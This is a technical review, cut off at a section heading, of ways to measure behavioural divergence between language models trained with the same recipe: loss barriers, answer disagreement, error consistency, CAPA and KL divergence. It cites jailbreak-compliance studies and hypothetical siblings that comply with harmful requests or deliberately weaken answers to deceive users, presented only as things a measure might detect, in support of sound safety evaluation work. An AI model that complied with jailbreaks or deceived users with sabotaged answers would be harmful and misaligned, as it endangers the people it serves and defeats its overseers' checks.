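# Measuring behavioral divergence between sibling language model training runs

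## Sibling runs, dispositions and what a loss barrier measures

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and adjust them over billions or trillions of tokens to reduce the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all positions, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. In post-training, they turn this base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and then often adjust it further with pairs of better and worse responses or with reinforcement learning. A chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes mostly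 from post-training.

Two training runs of the same recipe end with different weights, though usually at nearly the same loss. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. Graphics processors (GPUs) add some randomness of their own, since they may sum the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently.

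Two models trained with the same recipe can have equal loss on ordinary text even though one refuses, flatters or deceives in situations where the other does not. Several measures based on weights, outputs or internal activations might expose such a difference, but they are sensitive to different things.

### Kinds of sibling run

Sibling runs are training runs of one architecture and data recipe that differ only in seed, data order, hardware or what follows a shared checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through training). How much history two siblings share matters a good deal, so four cases need separate names:

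- *Independent siblings* go through pretraining separately from the start, with different seeds.
- *Same-seed reruns* also go through pretraining separately, but with identical initial weights and data order. Only hardware, software and GPU rounding can drive them apart.
- *Forked siblings* share a checkpoint and differ only after it.
- *Post-training twins* are two models built on one pretrained model by the same post-training with a different post-training seed. Strictly they are forked siblings with a very late fork.

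*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) forks one checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-1B, taken after about 49 billion tokens, into six branches. Each branch trained on a different final 500 million tokens, such as web text, mathematics or safety material, and then went through identical post-training.

In the only case checked for refusals, rerunning pretraining from the same seed produced models that behaved almost like independent siblings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter (1B) model twice more from its original seed, starting from bit-identical weights. They gave all the models the same safety training and recorded how often each complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant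 to get past a refusal. After a correction for sampling noise, compliance rates across the prompts correlated at 0.844 for same-seed models, 0.814 for independent siblings and 0.985 for post-training twins (called "MZ twins" in the paper, after monozygotic twins). Post-training twins behave alike because they share a finished pretraining run, and sharing only the seed makes little difference. The result rests on reruns of a single base model.

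Pretraining the same model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from a few public suites. Pythia is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten independent siblings per size, each with 154 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the way the training code packs documents into sequences, so no two siblings see quite the same training examples. All of them are base models without refusal training. Two of the ten 410M runs had loss spikes and ended as outliers in accuracy, so siblings occasionally differ in competence too.

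DataDecide, a suite by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), covers more varied data but has fewer seeds. Chang and colleagues describe it as covering 25 data recipes at 1B parameters, with three seeds per recipe and 100 billion tokens per run. Its base models do not refuse either, but Chang and colleagues gave all 75 safety training under two post-training seeds and published the resulting weights. MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues (2022), offers 25 runs of BERT, an encoder model that fills in hidden words and does not write replies, so it is of little direct use for studying refusal or deception.

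All of these models are small. The largest set of independent siblings that either group mentions is ten 7B runs by Madaan and colleagues. Chang and colleagues report that each run took about 15,000 hours on A100 GPUs, and Van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints are not public. The findings below about independent siblings therefore come from models far smaller than a deployed assistant.

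### Dispositions and abilities

An ability is what a model can do when asked in the right way. A disposition is its tendency to act in a certain way across a class of situations. Two models may be equally able to write a phishing email, but one may decline every request to do so while the other complies. Sycophancy is also a disposition, because a sycophantic model gives the correct answer until the user confidently states a wrong one.

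Tests of ability can miss such tendencies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which come from different families and so are not siblings. All three answered between 30% and 32% of the questions correctly, but they followed different policies on questions about events after their training data ended. Llama declined to answer 475 of the 487 such questions that it did not get right.

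Pretraining loss is even less sensitive to dispositions than accuracy on such a test, because it averages over text that contains hardly any harmful requests. If two siblings behave differently only on unusual prompts, their losses can agree to several decimal places, so a measure of dispositions has to detect differences that barely affect the average.

### The loss barrier

One way past the average loss is to look at the weights themselves. Siblings have the same architecture, so their weights correspond slot by slot and one can mix them. Write A and B for the two models' lists of weights, and L for the loss on some fixed evaluation text. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture (1−λ)A + λB moves along the straight line from A to B. The loss barrier is the height of the highest point on that line above the average of the two ends:

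barrier(A, B) = max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1−λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) define the barrier this way in *BUMP* and credit the definition to Frankle and colleagues (2020). Two models are "linearly mode connected" when the barrier between them is close to zero. In practice, researchers evaluate a handful of mixtures, commonly at steps of 0.1 in λ, and take the worst.

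The definition is misleading unless L(A) and L(B) are about equal. If the loss rises linearly from 2.0 at one end to 3.0 at the other, the formula gives a barrier of 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, even though the path has no hump. Other papers avoid this by subtracting the corresponding weighted average of the two end losses at each λ, which gives zero here. The two versions agree for siblings with nearly equal loss.

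Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between two Pythia models of 1B parameters. They are not perfect siblings, since one was trained on the Pile and the other on a version without duplicate documents. On Wikipedia text, the two original models had perplexities of 17.69 and 17.63. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so their losses were ln 17.69 = 2.873 and ln 17.63 = 2.870, with an average of 2.871. The model halfway between them had a perplexity of about 1,760, which is a loss of 7.473. The barrier is 7.473 − 2.871 = 4.60 nats. Loosely speaking, each original model's next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens, and the halfway model's are as uncertain as a choice among 1,760.

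It is tempting to conclude that the two parents must work very differently. That does not follow.

### High barriers between models that compute the same thing

Two networks that compute the same function can still have a loss barrier between them, as a small example shows. Each network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and replaces negative results with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the two neurons. Network A has hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so its output is always x. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so its output is also x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. If the task is to reproduce inputs of 1 and −1 and the loss is the mean squared error, both networks have loss 0 and the midpoint between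 them has loss 1, so the barrier is 1.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights are shuffled to match, a property called permutation symmetry. The 1B Pythia model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and nothing in training makes independent siblings end up with the same order. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that networks from different initializations are usually linearly connected once their neurons are put in corresponding order. According to Kiss and colleagues, Ainsworth and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an algorithm that matches neurons, but only for image networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal.

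Transformers have further freedoms of this sort, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) argues that exploiting them can lower the barrier or even remove it. The most important is a rotation. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. If one rotates that vector everywhere and counter-rotates each matrix that reads from it, the model's outputs stay the same. The normalization step does not interfere, because after a small rewriting of the weights it only rescales the vector. Attention heads, which move information between positions, allow a similar change. One can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and its key matrix by the inverse transpose without changing the attention pattern, although some schemes for encoding word positions restrict the choice.

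Li and Shen tried to remove all of this before measuring the barrier. They first looked for the rotation, the pairing of heads and the pairing of neurons that bring the two sets of weights closest. Then they refined the continuous transformations by gradient descent on the loss of the mixtures, moving both models toward a common coordinate system. None of these steps changes what either parent computes.

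| Pair of models | Raw barrier (nats) | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 1.8B models on two different corpora | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Twin | 8.10 | 1.53 |

About 95% of the loss barrier between the 1B Pythia models came from differences in their coordinates, so a raw barrier between independent siblings is almost useless as a sign of divergence.

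A barrier measured after alignment is better, but it is hard to interpret because it depends on how well one searched for the alignment. For the same two 1B models, matching the weights alone left a barrier of 4.75, slightly worse than no alignment. An earlier method that learns transformations for one of the two models brought it to 0.42, and learning them for both brought it to 0.23. An aligned barrier is therefore an upper limit on what the best alignment would leave. When it stays high, as with the OLMo pair, the models may differ or the search may have failed. The order of the rows also casts some doubt on the measure, because two models trained on entirely different corpora (FineWeb-Edu and the Pile) ended up with a third of the OLMo pair's barrier, though the comparison mixes sizes and architectures.

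Conversely, the low figures may understate the barrier. Li and Shen fitted the transformations on several hundred million tokens of Wikipedia text, which is a sort of training for the mixtures even though it leaves the parents unchanged. This is a likely reason why the perplexity a tenth of the way along the aligned path was 12.99, well below that of either parent. The gains did not carry over to other tasks. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original 1B model scored 83.9% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On PIQA, a commonsense test where guessing gives 50%, they scored 71.0% and 56.4%. So even a barrier of 0.23 nats on one kind of text can coexist with a large loss of ability along the path.

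Starting both runs from the same initialization does not reliably remove the false alarms. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of small networks from the same initialization with different data orders, and measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss. Some of the networks were purely linear, so they could learn only a linear classifier regardless of depth. With the Adam optimizer, two such four-layer networks had an error barrier of 47.7 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.005, but only 0.07 at a rate of 0.001. Both settings gave networks with over 90% test accuracy. The pair trained at the higher rate is unlikely to have found two deeply different strategies for the task, so the barrier mostly reflects the optimizer.

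### Low barriers between models that behave differently

The opposite error, treating siblings as alike because no loss barrier separates them, matters more for dispositions because it gives false comfort. It arises mainly with forked siblings. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes the standard experiment, in which several networks train on the same data order up to a chosen epoch and on different orders after it. If the split comes late enough, loss stays low along the straight line between any two of the finished networks' weights. The split need not be very late, and *Model Merging* (2026) also finds that networks commit to one connected region early in training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) goes further, saying that linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early trajectory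 or an alignment of the weights.

By default, then, we should expect a loss barrier near zero between forked siblings or post-training twins, because they share a common ancestor. What either model learned after the fork may not affect the barrier at all, for two reasons.

One is the weight of the relevant prompts in the loss. Suppose a fraction ε of the evaluation text calls on the disposition in question and the rest is ordinary. The loss is then (1−ε) times the ordinary loss plus ε times the loss on those prompts, and the same holds, as an upper limit, for the barrier:

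barrier ≤ (1−ε) × barrier on ordinary text + ε × barrier on the relevant prompts

On held-out web text, ε is tiny for refusal and perhaps zero for deception of a user, so what the models do on prompts that elicit these behaviors has almost no effect on the average loss.

Measuring the barrier only on the relevant prompts can still miss a difference in disposition, because a barrier compares the loss at the middle of the line between two models with the loss at its ends, and doesn't compare the ends with each other. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1+e^(−w)). Model A has w = 2 and refuses 88% of the time, while model B has w = −2 and refuses 12% of the time. If half the reference answers in the evaluation set refuse and half comply, each model has a loss of 1.13 nats. The midpoint, w = 0, refuses half the time and has a lower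 loss of 0.69 nats. The loss along the line never rises above its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero even though the two models have opposite dispositions on the prompts being tested.

### The case for barriers

The best evidence for barriers concerns differences that don't show up in average loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether image classifiers that rely on different features, such as an object's shape or its background, are linearly connected.

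To define "relying on the same thing", they suppose that independent hidden factors, such as shape and background, generate every image and its label. An intervention resets one factor and leaves the others unchanged, for instance by putting the same object in front of a random background. A model is *invariant* to an intervention if its expected loss does not change. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. Despite the word "mechanistic", this definition is based on behavior under a chosen list of changes to the input and does not refer to neurons or circuits.

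They conjecture that if two models with low loss cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The abstract presents this as demonstrated, but the paper proves it only for a network with a single hidden layer in a simplified setting and supports it elsewhere with experiments.

The experiments add a shortcut to the training data. In one, Lubana and colleagues added a three-by-three-pixel box to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the box's position to indicate the class. A network trained on such images learns to rely on the box and largely ignores the picture. One can check this by moving the box at random, or by swapping the picture while leaving the box in place. Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks trained with the boxes and networks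 trained without them, but no straight ones, even after permuting the neurons.

They then took networks that relied on the boxes and fine-tuned them on clean images. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the boxes. With a large rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the boxes. When the box had predicted the class perfectly during pretraining, a barrier and a change of behavior appeared even at small rates, presumably because the network had learned nothing else it could reuse.

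In a last experiment, Lubana and colleagues turned this observation into a method. They fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images with two added loss terms. One forces the loss up along the line back to the old weights, and the other pulls together the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes. For a network that had seen boxes on 60% of its training images, ordinary fine-tuning gave 75.7% accuracy on clean images and 83.4% when the box pointed to the right label but the picture showed something else. The barrier method gave 74.1% and 8.75%, the latter about chance. The two networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, but the ordinarily fine-tuned one hardly uses the rest of the picture when a box is present. Both terms were necessary, because forcing a barrier changes the mechanism but does not determine which new one the network learns.

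Juneja and colleagues reached a similar result for text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023). They evaluated fine-tuned classifiers on test sets that distinguish two ways of generalizing from the same training data. According to Lubana and colleagues, classifiers without a low-loss line between them relied on different attributes of the input. Loss barriers therefore revealed a difference in strategy between classifiers that scored equally on the ordinary test.

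### From shortcuts to dispositions

Both findings show that a barrier can detect a difference that the usual test score does not. But there are several reasons to doubt that this carries over to refusal or sycophancy in language models.

Under the conjecture, a barrier that survives alignment would be evidence of different mechanisms, but Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of one is not evidence of similar mechanisms. Their counterexample is a linear model, where any weighted average of two solutions to the same equations is also a solution, whichever inputs the two rely on. They regard such cases as exceptional and mainly theoretical. They also show in a simplified setup that a straight low-loss line can connect two different mechanisms only if they are similarly complex. "Refuse this sort of request" and "comply with it" may well be similarly complex, so such a line could connect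 them, but this is not guaranteed.

The planted box also had a large effect. It appeared on most of the training images and determined the answer. When Lubana and colleagues moved it at random, the accuracy of the ordinarily fine-tuned network fell from 98.4% to 23.6%. A habit that governs nearly every prediction must involve a good part of the network's computation, so it is unsurprising that replacing it with another moves the weights across a loss barrier. A disposition that appears only on a few unusual prompts has much less effect on the loss. Their definition of mechanistic similarity can miss such a disposition too, because it counts two models as similar if they differ only on inputs that none of the chosen interventions produce.

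The alignment step is also harder for language models, because symmetries other than permutations matter in transformers. When Li and Shen left out the transformation inside attention heads that links the value and output matrices, the barrier between their 160M models rose from 0.18 to 0.37. Lubana and colleagues corrected for permutations and thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter much. Applying their conjecture to independent siblings requires confidence that no better alignment exists, which nobody can currently have.

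No study seems to have measured both loss barriers and dispositions on the same decoder language models. The nearest is perhaps *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which argues that one can interpolate between a model's "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and its "Thinking" version, which reasons at length first, without the mixtures degenerating. If the argument is right, the two versions are a natural example of models with a low barrier and plainly different habits, but they were designed to differ, and anyone can see the difference in a single reply.

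The missing experiment looks feasible. Chang and colleagues released models that include three pairs of independent siblings for each of 25 data recipes, all with known refusal rates on thousands of prompts. One could align each of the 75 pairs, measure the remaining barrier, and see whether it is higher for pairs whose two models refuse different prompts.

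## Counting the answers on which two runs disagree

A loss barrier depends on the models that lie between two siblings. A more direct comparison is to put the same questions to both siblings and count how often their answers differ. Prediction disagreement is that count as a share of all the questions:

disagreement(A, B) = number of inputs with different answers ÷ number of inputs

The disagreement rate can be computed without the models' weights, an alignment of the two networks or an answer key, but interpreting it requires the models' accuracy, because low disagreement may mean only that the questions were easy. Suppose models A and B are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, only A is right on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the questions and only B on another 9%, so they disagree on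 18%. If they are never wrong on the same question, they disagree on 20%, which is the maximum. For two models that are each right 99% of the time, the maximum is 2%.

### Correcting for chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction called error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is ab + (1−a)(1−b). Error consistency is the excess over that expectation, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

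κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

For the two 90% models, the expected overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they disagree on 6% of the questions, the observed overlap is 0.94 and κ = 0.12 ÷ 0.18 = 0.67. A κ of 1 means the models err on the same questions, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues regard shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Similarly, two sibling runs might agree on every question in a test for different reasons, then disagree on questions outside it.

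The formula is defined for right and wrong answers, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals if "refused" replaces "right". Two siblings that each refuse 95% of a set of prompts would agree on 90.5% of them by chance.

Error consistency has two other weaknesses, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is for multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. It keeps the formula for κ but changes both inputs:

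observed = average over questions of the sum over options of p_A(option) × p_B(option)

expected = ab + (1−a)(1−b) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities.

CAPA can detect a difference that a count of differing answers misses. Suppose that on two yes-or-no questions, model A gives the right answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, and model B gives it 0.55 and 0.95. Both models prefer the right answer on both questions, so disagreement is zero. The observed term is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.545 on each question, the expected term is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and CAPA is −0.08 ÷ 0.375 = −0.21.

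However, model A's CAPA with itself is only +0.21. A model that gave a probability of 0.9 to the right answer of every yes-or-no question would score 0 against a copy of itself, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.82. CAPA measures how much two models' mistakes and uncertainty fall on the same questions, and a model that is equally confident on every question has no such pattern. Siblings can therefore have a low CAPA without diverging, so each sibling's score with itself is needed for comparison.

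### Equal test scores, different generalization

The best-known evidence that siblings can match on a test and diverge outside it comes from BERT, an encoder model that is now outdated. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top, so they are an early counterpart of post-training twins.

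The 100 models looked much alike on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs by every measure used here. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and an average pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples and disagreed on 6.9%. Models that give the same label are both right or both wrong, so the observed overlap was at least 0.931. The expected overlap at 84% accuracy is 0.73, so error consistency was at least 0.74.

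McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using this shortcut will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Answers on HANS are binary, so the best and worst models disagreed on 66% of these pairs, nearly ten times the average disagreement rate on the ordinary test.

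Unusual sentences did not always separate the models, which were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Even among sentences where shared words mislead, all 100 models failed almost every passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers"), with accuracies between 0% and 4%. A test that included only these passives would have shown almost no difference between the models. To expose a difference in disposition, prompts must be out of distribution and also of a kind for which training left the answer open.

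Juneja and colleagues measured loss barriers among these same 100 models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that sorting the models by which are connected at low loss gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their success on the misleading sentences. So forked siblings can have a loss barrier between them even when they share all of pretraining.

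The usual name for this is underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It means that several solutions minimize the training loss equally well, so the seed, rather than the data, determines which one a run ends up with.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary even more. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) could measure this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, though only on ordinary test questions. They pretrained BERT with 10 seeds at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every pretrained model five times per task.

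Two models fine-tuned with different seeds from the same pretraining run disagreed on 7.2% to 8.6% of MNLI examples, depending on model size. When their pretraining seeds also differed, they disagreed on 10.1% to 10.7%. Changing the fine-tuning seed thus accounted for most of the disagreement, and changing the pretraining seed as well added 1.5 to 3.5 points. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across runs was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

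The refusal results of Chang and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their post-training twins behaved almost identically and their independent siblings did not. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they differ in many ways. Fine-tuning BERT starts from a randomly initialized classifier, which safety training of a chat model does not require. Zhong and colleagues also counted single answers to ordinary questions, so the answer to any question near a model's decision boundary could flip, while Chang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts and corrected for sampling noise. Still, the BERT result is a poor guide to which seed matters for refusal.

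In the same data, one can easily mistake seed noise for the effect of a change in recipe. In a simple comparison, BERT-Large was wrong and BERT-Base right on 4.5% of the examples, but two BERT-Base models with different seeds disagreed on about 8%. To measure this noise, Zhong and colleagues took ten pretrained models of each size and formed two mixed groups, each with five of the smaller and five of the larger. Any difference between the mixed groups is due to chance, so they attributed only the excess over it to model size. By this standard, BERT-Large was truly worse than BERT-Mini, the smallest model, on at least 4% of the examples, despite being 10 points more accurate overall. The method works equally well for comparing two data recipes or two versions of safety training, if there are several seeds of each.

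### Agreement between decoder models

For decoder models, which generate text, the most direct figures come from the ten-seed PolyPythias suite. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ to compare each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the seed 0 run. Cohen's κ has the same form as error consistency, but it compares the chosen options and estimates chance agreement from how often each model picks each option.

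Agreement (κ) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Over the same later period, each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers. The siblings therefore settled on different answers, even though their accuracies were mostly close. If two siblings each choose all four options on a test equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they give different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

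The early peak is probably misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models initially choose the same wrong baseline answer, and agreement then falls as they learn. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured KL divergence and also found sharp convergence followed by sharp divergence. The final κ of 0.5 partly reflects shared correct answers, because Cohen's κ does not correct for accuracy. Two models that are right on 60% of four-option questions, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would have a κ of 0.22. Van der Wal's models are also small, and on several of the tests all of them did no better than guessing, so runs of a capable assistant may disagree much less.

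A newer study finds smaller differences between runs, partly because its measure is coarser. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each combination of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, it converted accuracy into a score from 0 to 1 and took the gap between the best and worst seeds. The median gap was 0.02, and one in ten combinations had a gap above 0.16. But two models with the same score can still disagree on individual pairs. If each gets 75% of the pairs right, they may disagree on anywhere from none to half of the pairs.

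These tests all measure ability, and Chang and colleagues note that none of the earlier seed studies they discuss includes a model trained to refuse.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Disagreement on individual answers may not matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for this view. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so they were not really better models.

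Errors on different images were almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Such errors cancel over a large test, so accuracy varies little between runs. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the underlying distribution of images had a standard deviation of just 0.033 percentage points between runs.

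Individual predictions nevertheless differed. After longer training, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Two runs with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% when Jordan multiplied a single initial weight in one of them by 1.001. Evidently, a disagreement rate of this size doesn't show that the two models started out meaningfully different.

Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 that if runs are calibrated as a group, the expected disagreement between two of them equals their average error rate. In a calibrated group, for example, 30% of the images that 30% of runs call a cat really are cats. Two calibrated models with 90% accuracy would disagree on 10% of questions, giving an error consistency of 0.44. The BERT classifiers disagreed on less than half as many examples as they got wrong, so they shared more mistakes than this theory predicts.

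Jordan's conclusion holds for test data that resemble the training data, and he names shifted data as an exception. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five test sets.

| Test set | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match the original | 0.071 |
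| ObjectNet (shifted) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (shifted) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (shifted) | 0.257 |

The variation on sketches is more than seven times that on the validation set, though still small in absolute terms. The BERT models varied far more, with a standard deviation of 17 points in accuracy on the swapped subjects and objects. If errors on individual sentences had been as independent as those on Jordan's images, the standard deviation would have been at most 4 points, even on a test of only 100 sentences. A model that failed one swap was likely to fail the others, so the differences did not average out across sentences.

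Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy between runs equals the average covariance between their errors on two randomly drawn examples. A difference in disposition should produce this kind of covariance, because a sibling that complies with one disguised request is more likely to comply with the next. The disagreement rate doesn't capture this. If two siblings differ on 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, the rate is 10% whether each sibling complies on about 50 of those 100 or one complies on 95. Only the second case shows that one sibling is more compliant overall.

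An even split doesn't rule out a difference either, since one sibling might comply with medical requests and the other with requests about hacking. A remedy suggested by Jordan's split test is to use half of the prompts to find the categories in which one sibling complies more often, then check whether the same sibling also complies more often in those categories on the other half.

Disagreements between two runs can matter on individual prompts even when they cancel out on average. Two siblings may refuse equally often overall, but a jailbreak that works on only one of them is still a problem for that model's developer.

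### What a single answer leaves out

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two assistants almost never write the same reply word for word. Researchers must therefore first sort the replies into categories, such as refusing and complying, usually with another language model as the judge. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares two such judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a 70B Llama model, on about 35,000 replies. Using three categories, the judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, with a Cohen's κ of 0.62. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, presumably because most replies fell into one category.

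Two competent judges disagreed on 10.9% of identical texts, which is as large as the disagreement between many pairs of siblings. Having one judge label both siblings avoids part of this problem, but the judge may still put similar replies in different categories because their wording differs. The judge should not be one of the siblings, because Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. Broad categories can also hide differences between siblings. If "complied" covers both an honest answer and a deliberately weakened one, two siblings can agree on every prompt while only one of them deceives the user.

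Comparing only one answer per prompt can also hide differences between runs. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Suppose that under ordinary sampling, sibling A complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and sibling B 45% of the time. Both are more likely to refuse, so greedy decoding will typically give two refusals and no disagreement. But if 1,000 users made that request under ordinary sampling, A would comply about 50 times and B about 450.

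Drawing one random reply from each sibling does not solve this. A and B would then disagree with probability 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 45.5%. Two replies from B would disagree with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5%, so B would appear to differ more from itself than from A. Telling the siblings apart on such a prompt requires sampling many replies from each and comparing how often each gives a particular answer.

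## KL divergence on held-out and out-of-distribution prompts

Sampling many replies is slow and can miss a reply that a model gives once in a thousand tries. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before sampling one, so we can also compare two siblings' probabilities directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

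### From one token to a whole response

For a given context, meaning all the text so far, the per-token KL from model A to model B is

KL(A‖B) = sum over tokens of p_A(token) × ln(p_A(token) ÷ p_B(token))

It is zero if both models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

Siblings with equal loss can have a large KL between them. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and model B gives it 0.3. Each has an average loss of 0.780 nats (the minimum possible is 0.693), yet the KL between them is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 0.339 nats. The losses are equal because A and B differ from the text's distribution by the same amount, but in opposite directions.

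Response-level KL applies the same formula to complete responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the response-level KL becomes a sum too:

KL(A‖B) for a prompt = expected sum of the per-token KLs along a response sampled from A

A KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response, because 0.05 nats at each token of a 200-token response adds up to 10 nats.

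There are infinitely many possible responses, so we can't compute the response-level KL exactly. The simplest estimate samples responses from A and averages ln(p_A ÷ p_B) over them. It is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. For example, if A says "yes" with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, the true KL is 0.020 nats, but a single sample gives either +0.182 or −0.223. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend computing the exact per-token KL at every position of each sampled response and summing over positions. They prove that this estimate has the same expected value as the simplest one and never a higher variance. It requires no extra computation, since both models already produce the full set of probabilities. A popular alternative by Schulman is never negative, but Amini and colleagues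 found that its variance can grow without limit.

The exact per-token sum also helps find rare dispositions. If A would open its reply with "Sure" once in a thousand tries, twenty sampled replies will probably contain no such opening, but the KL at the first position still includes its probability.

### Direction, tokenizers and whole-text estimates

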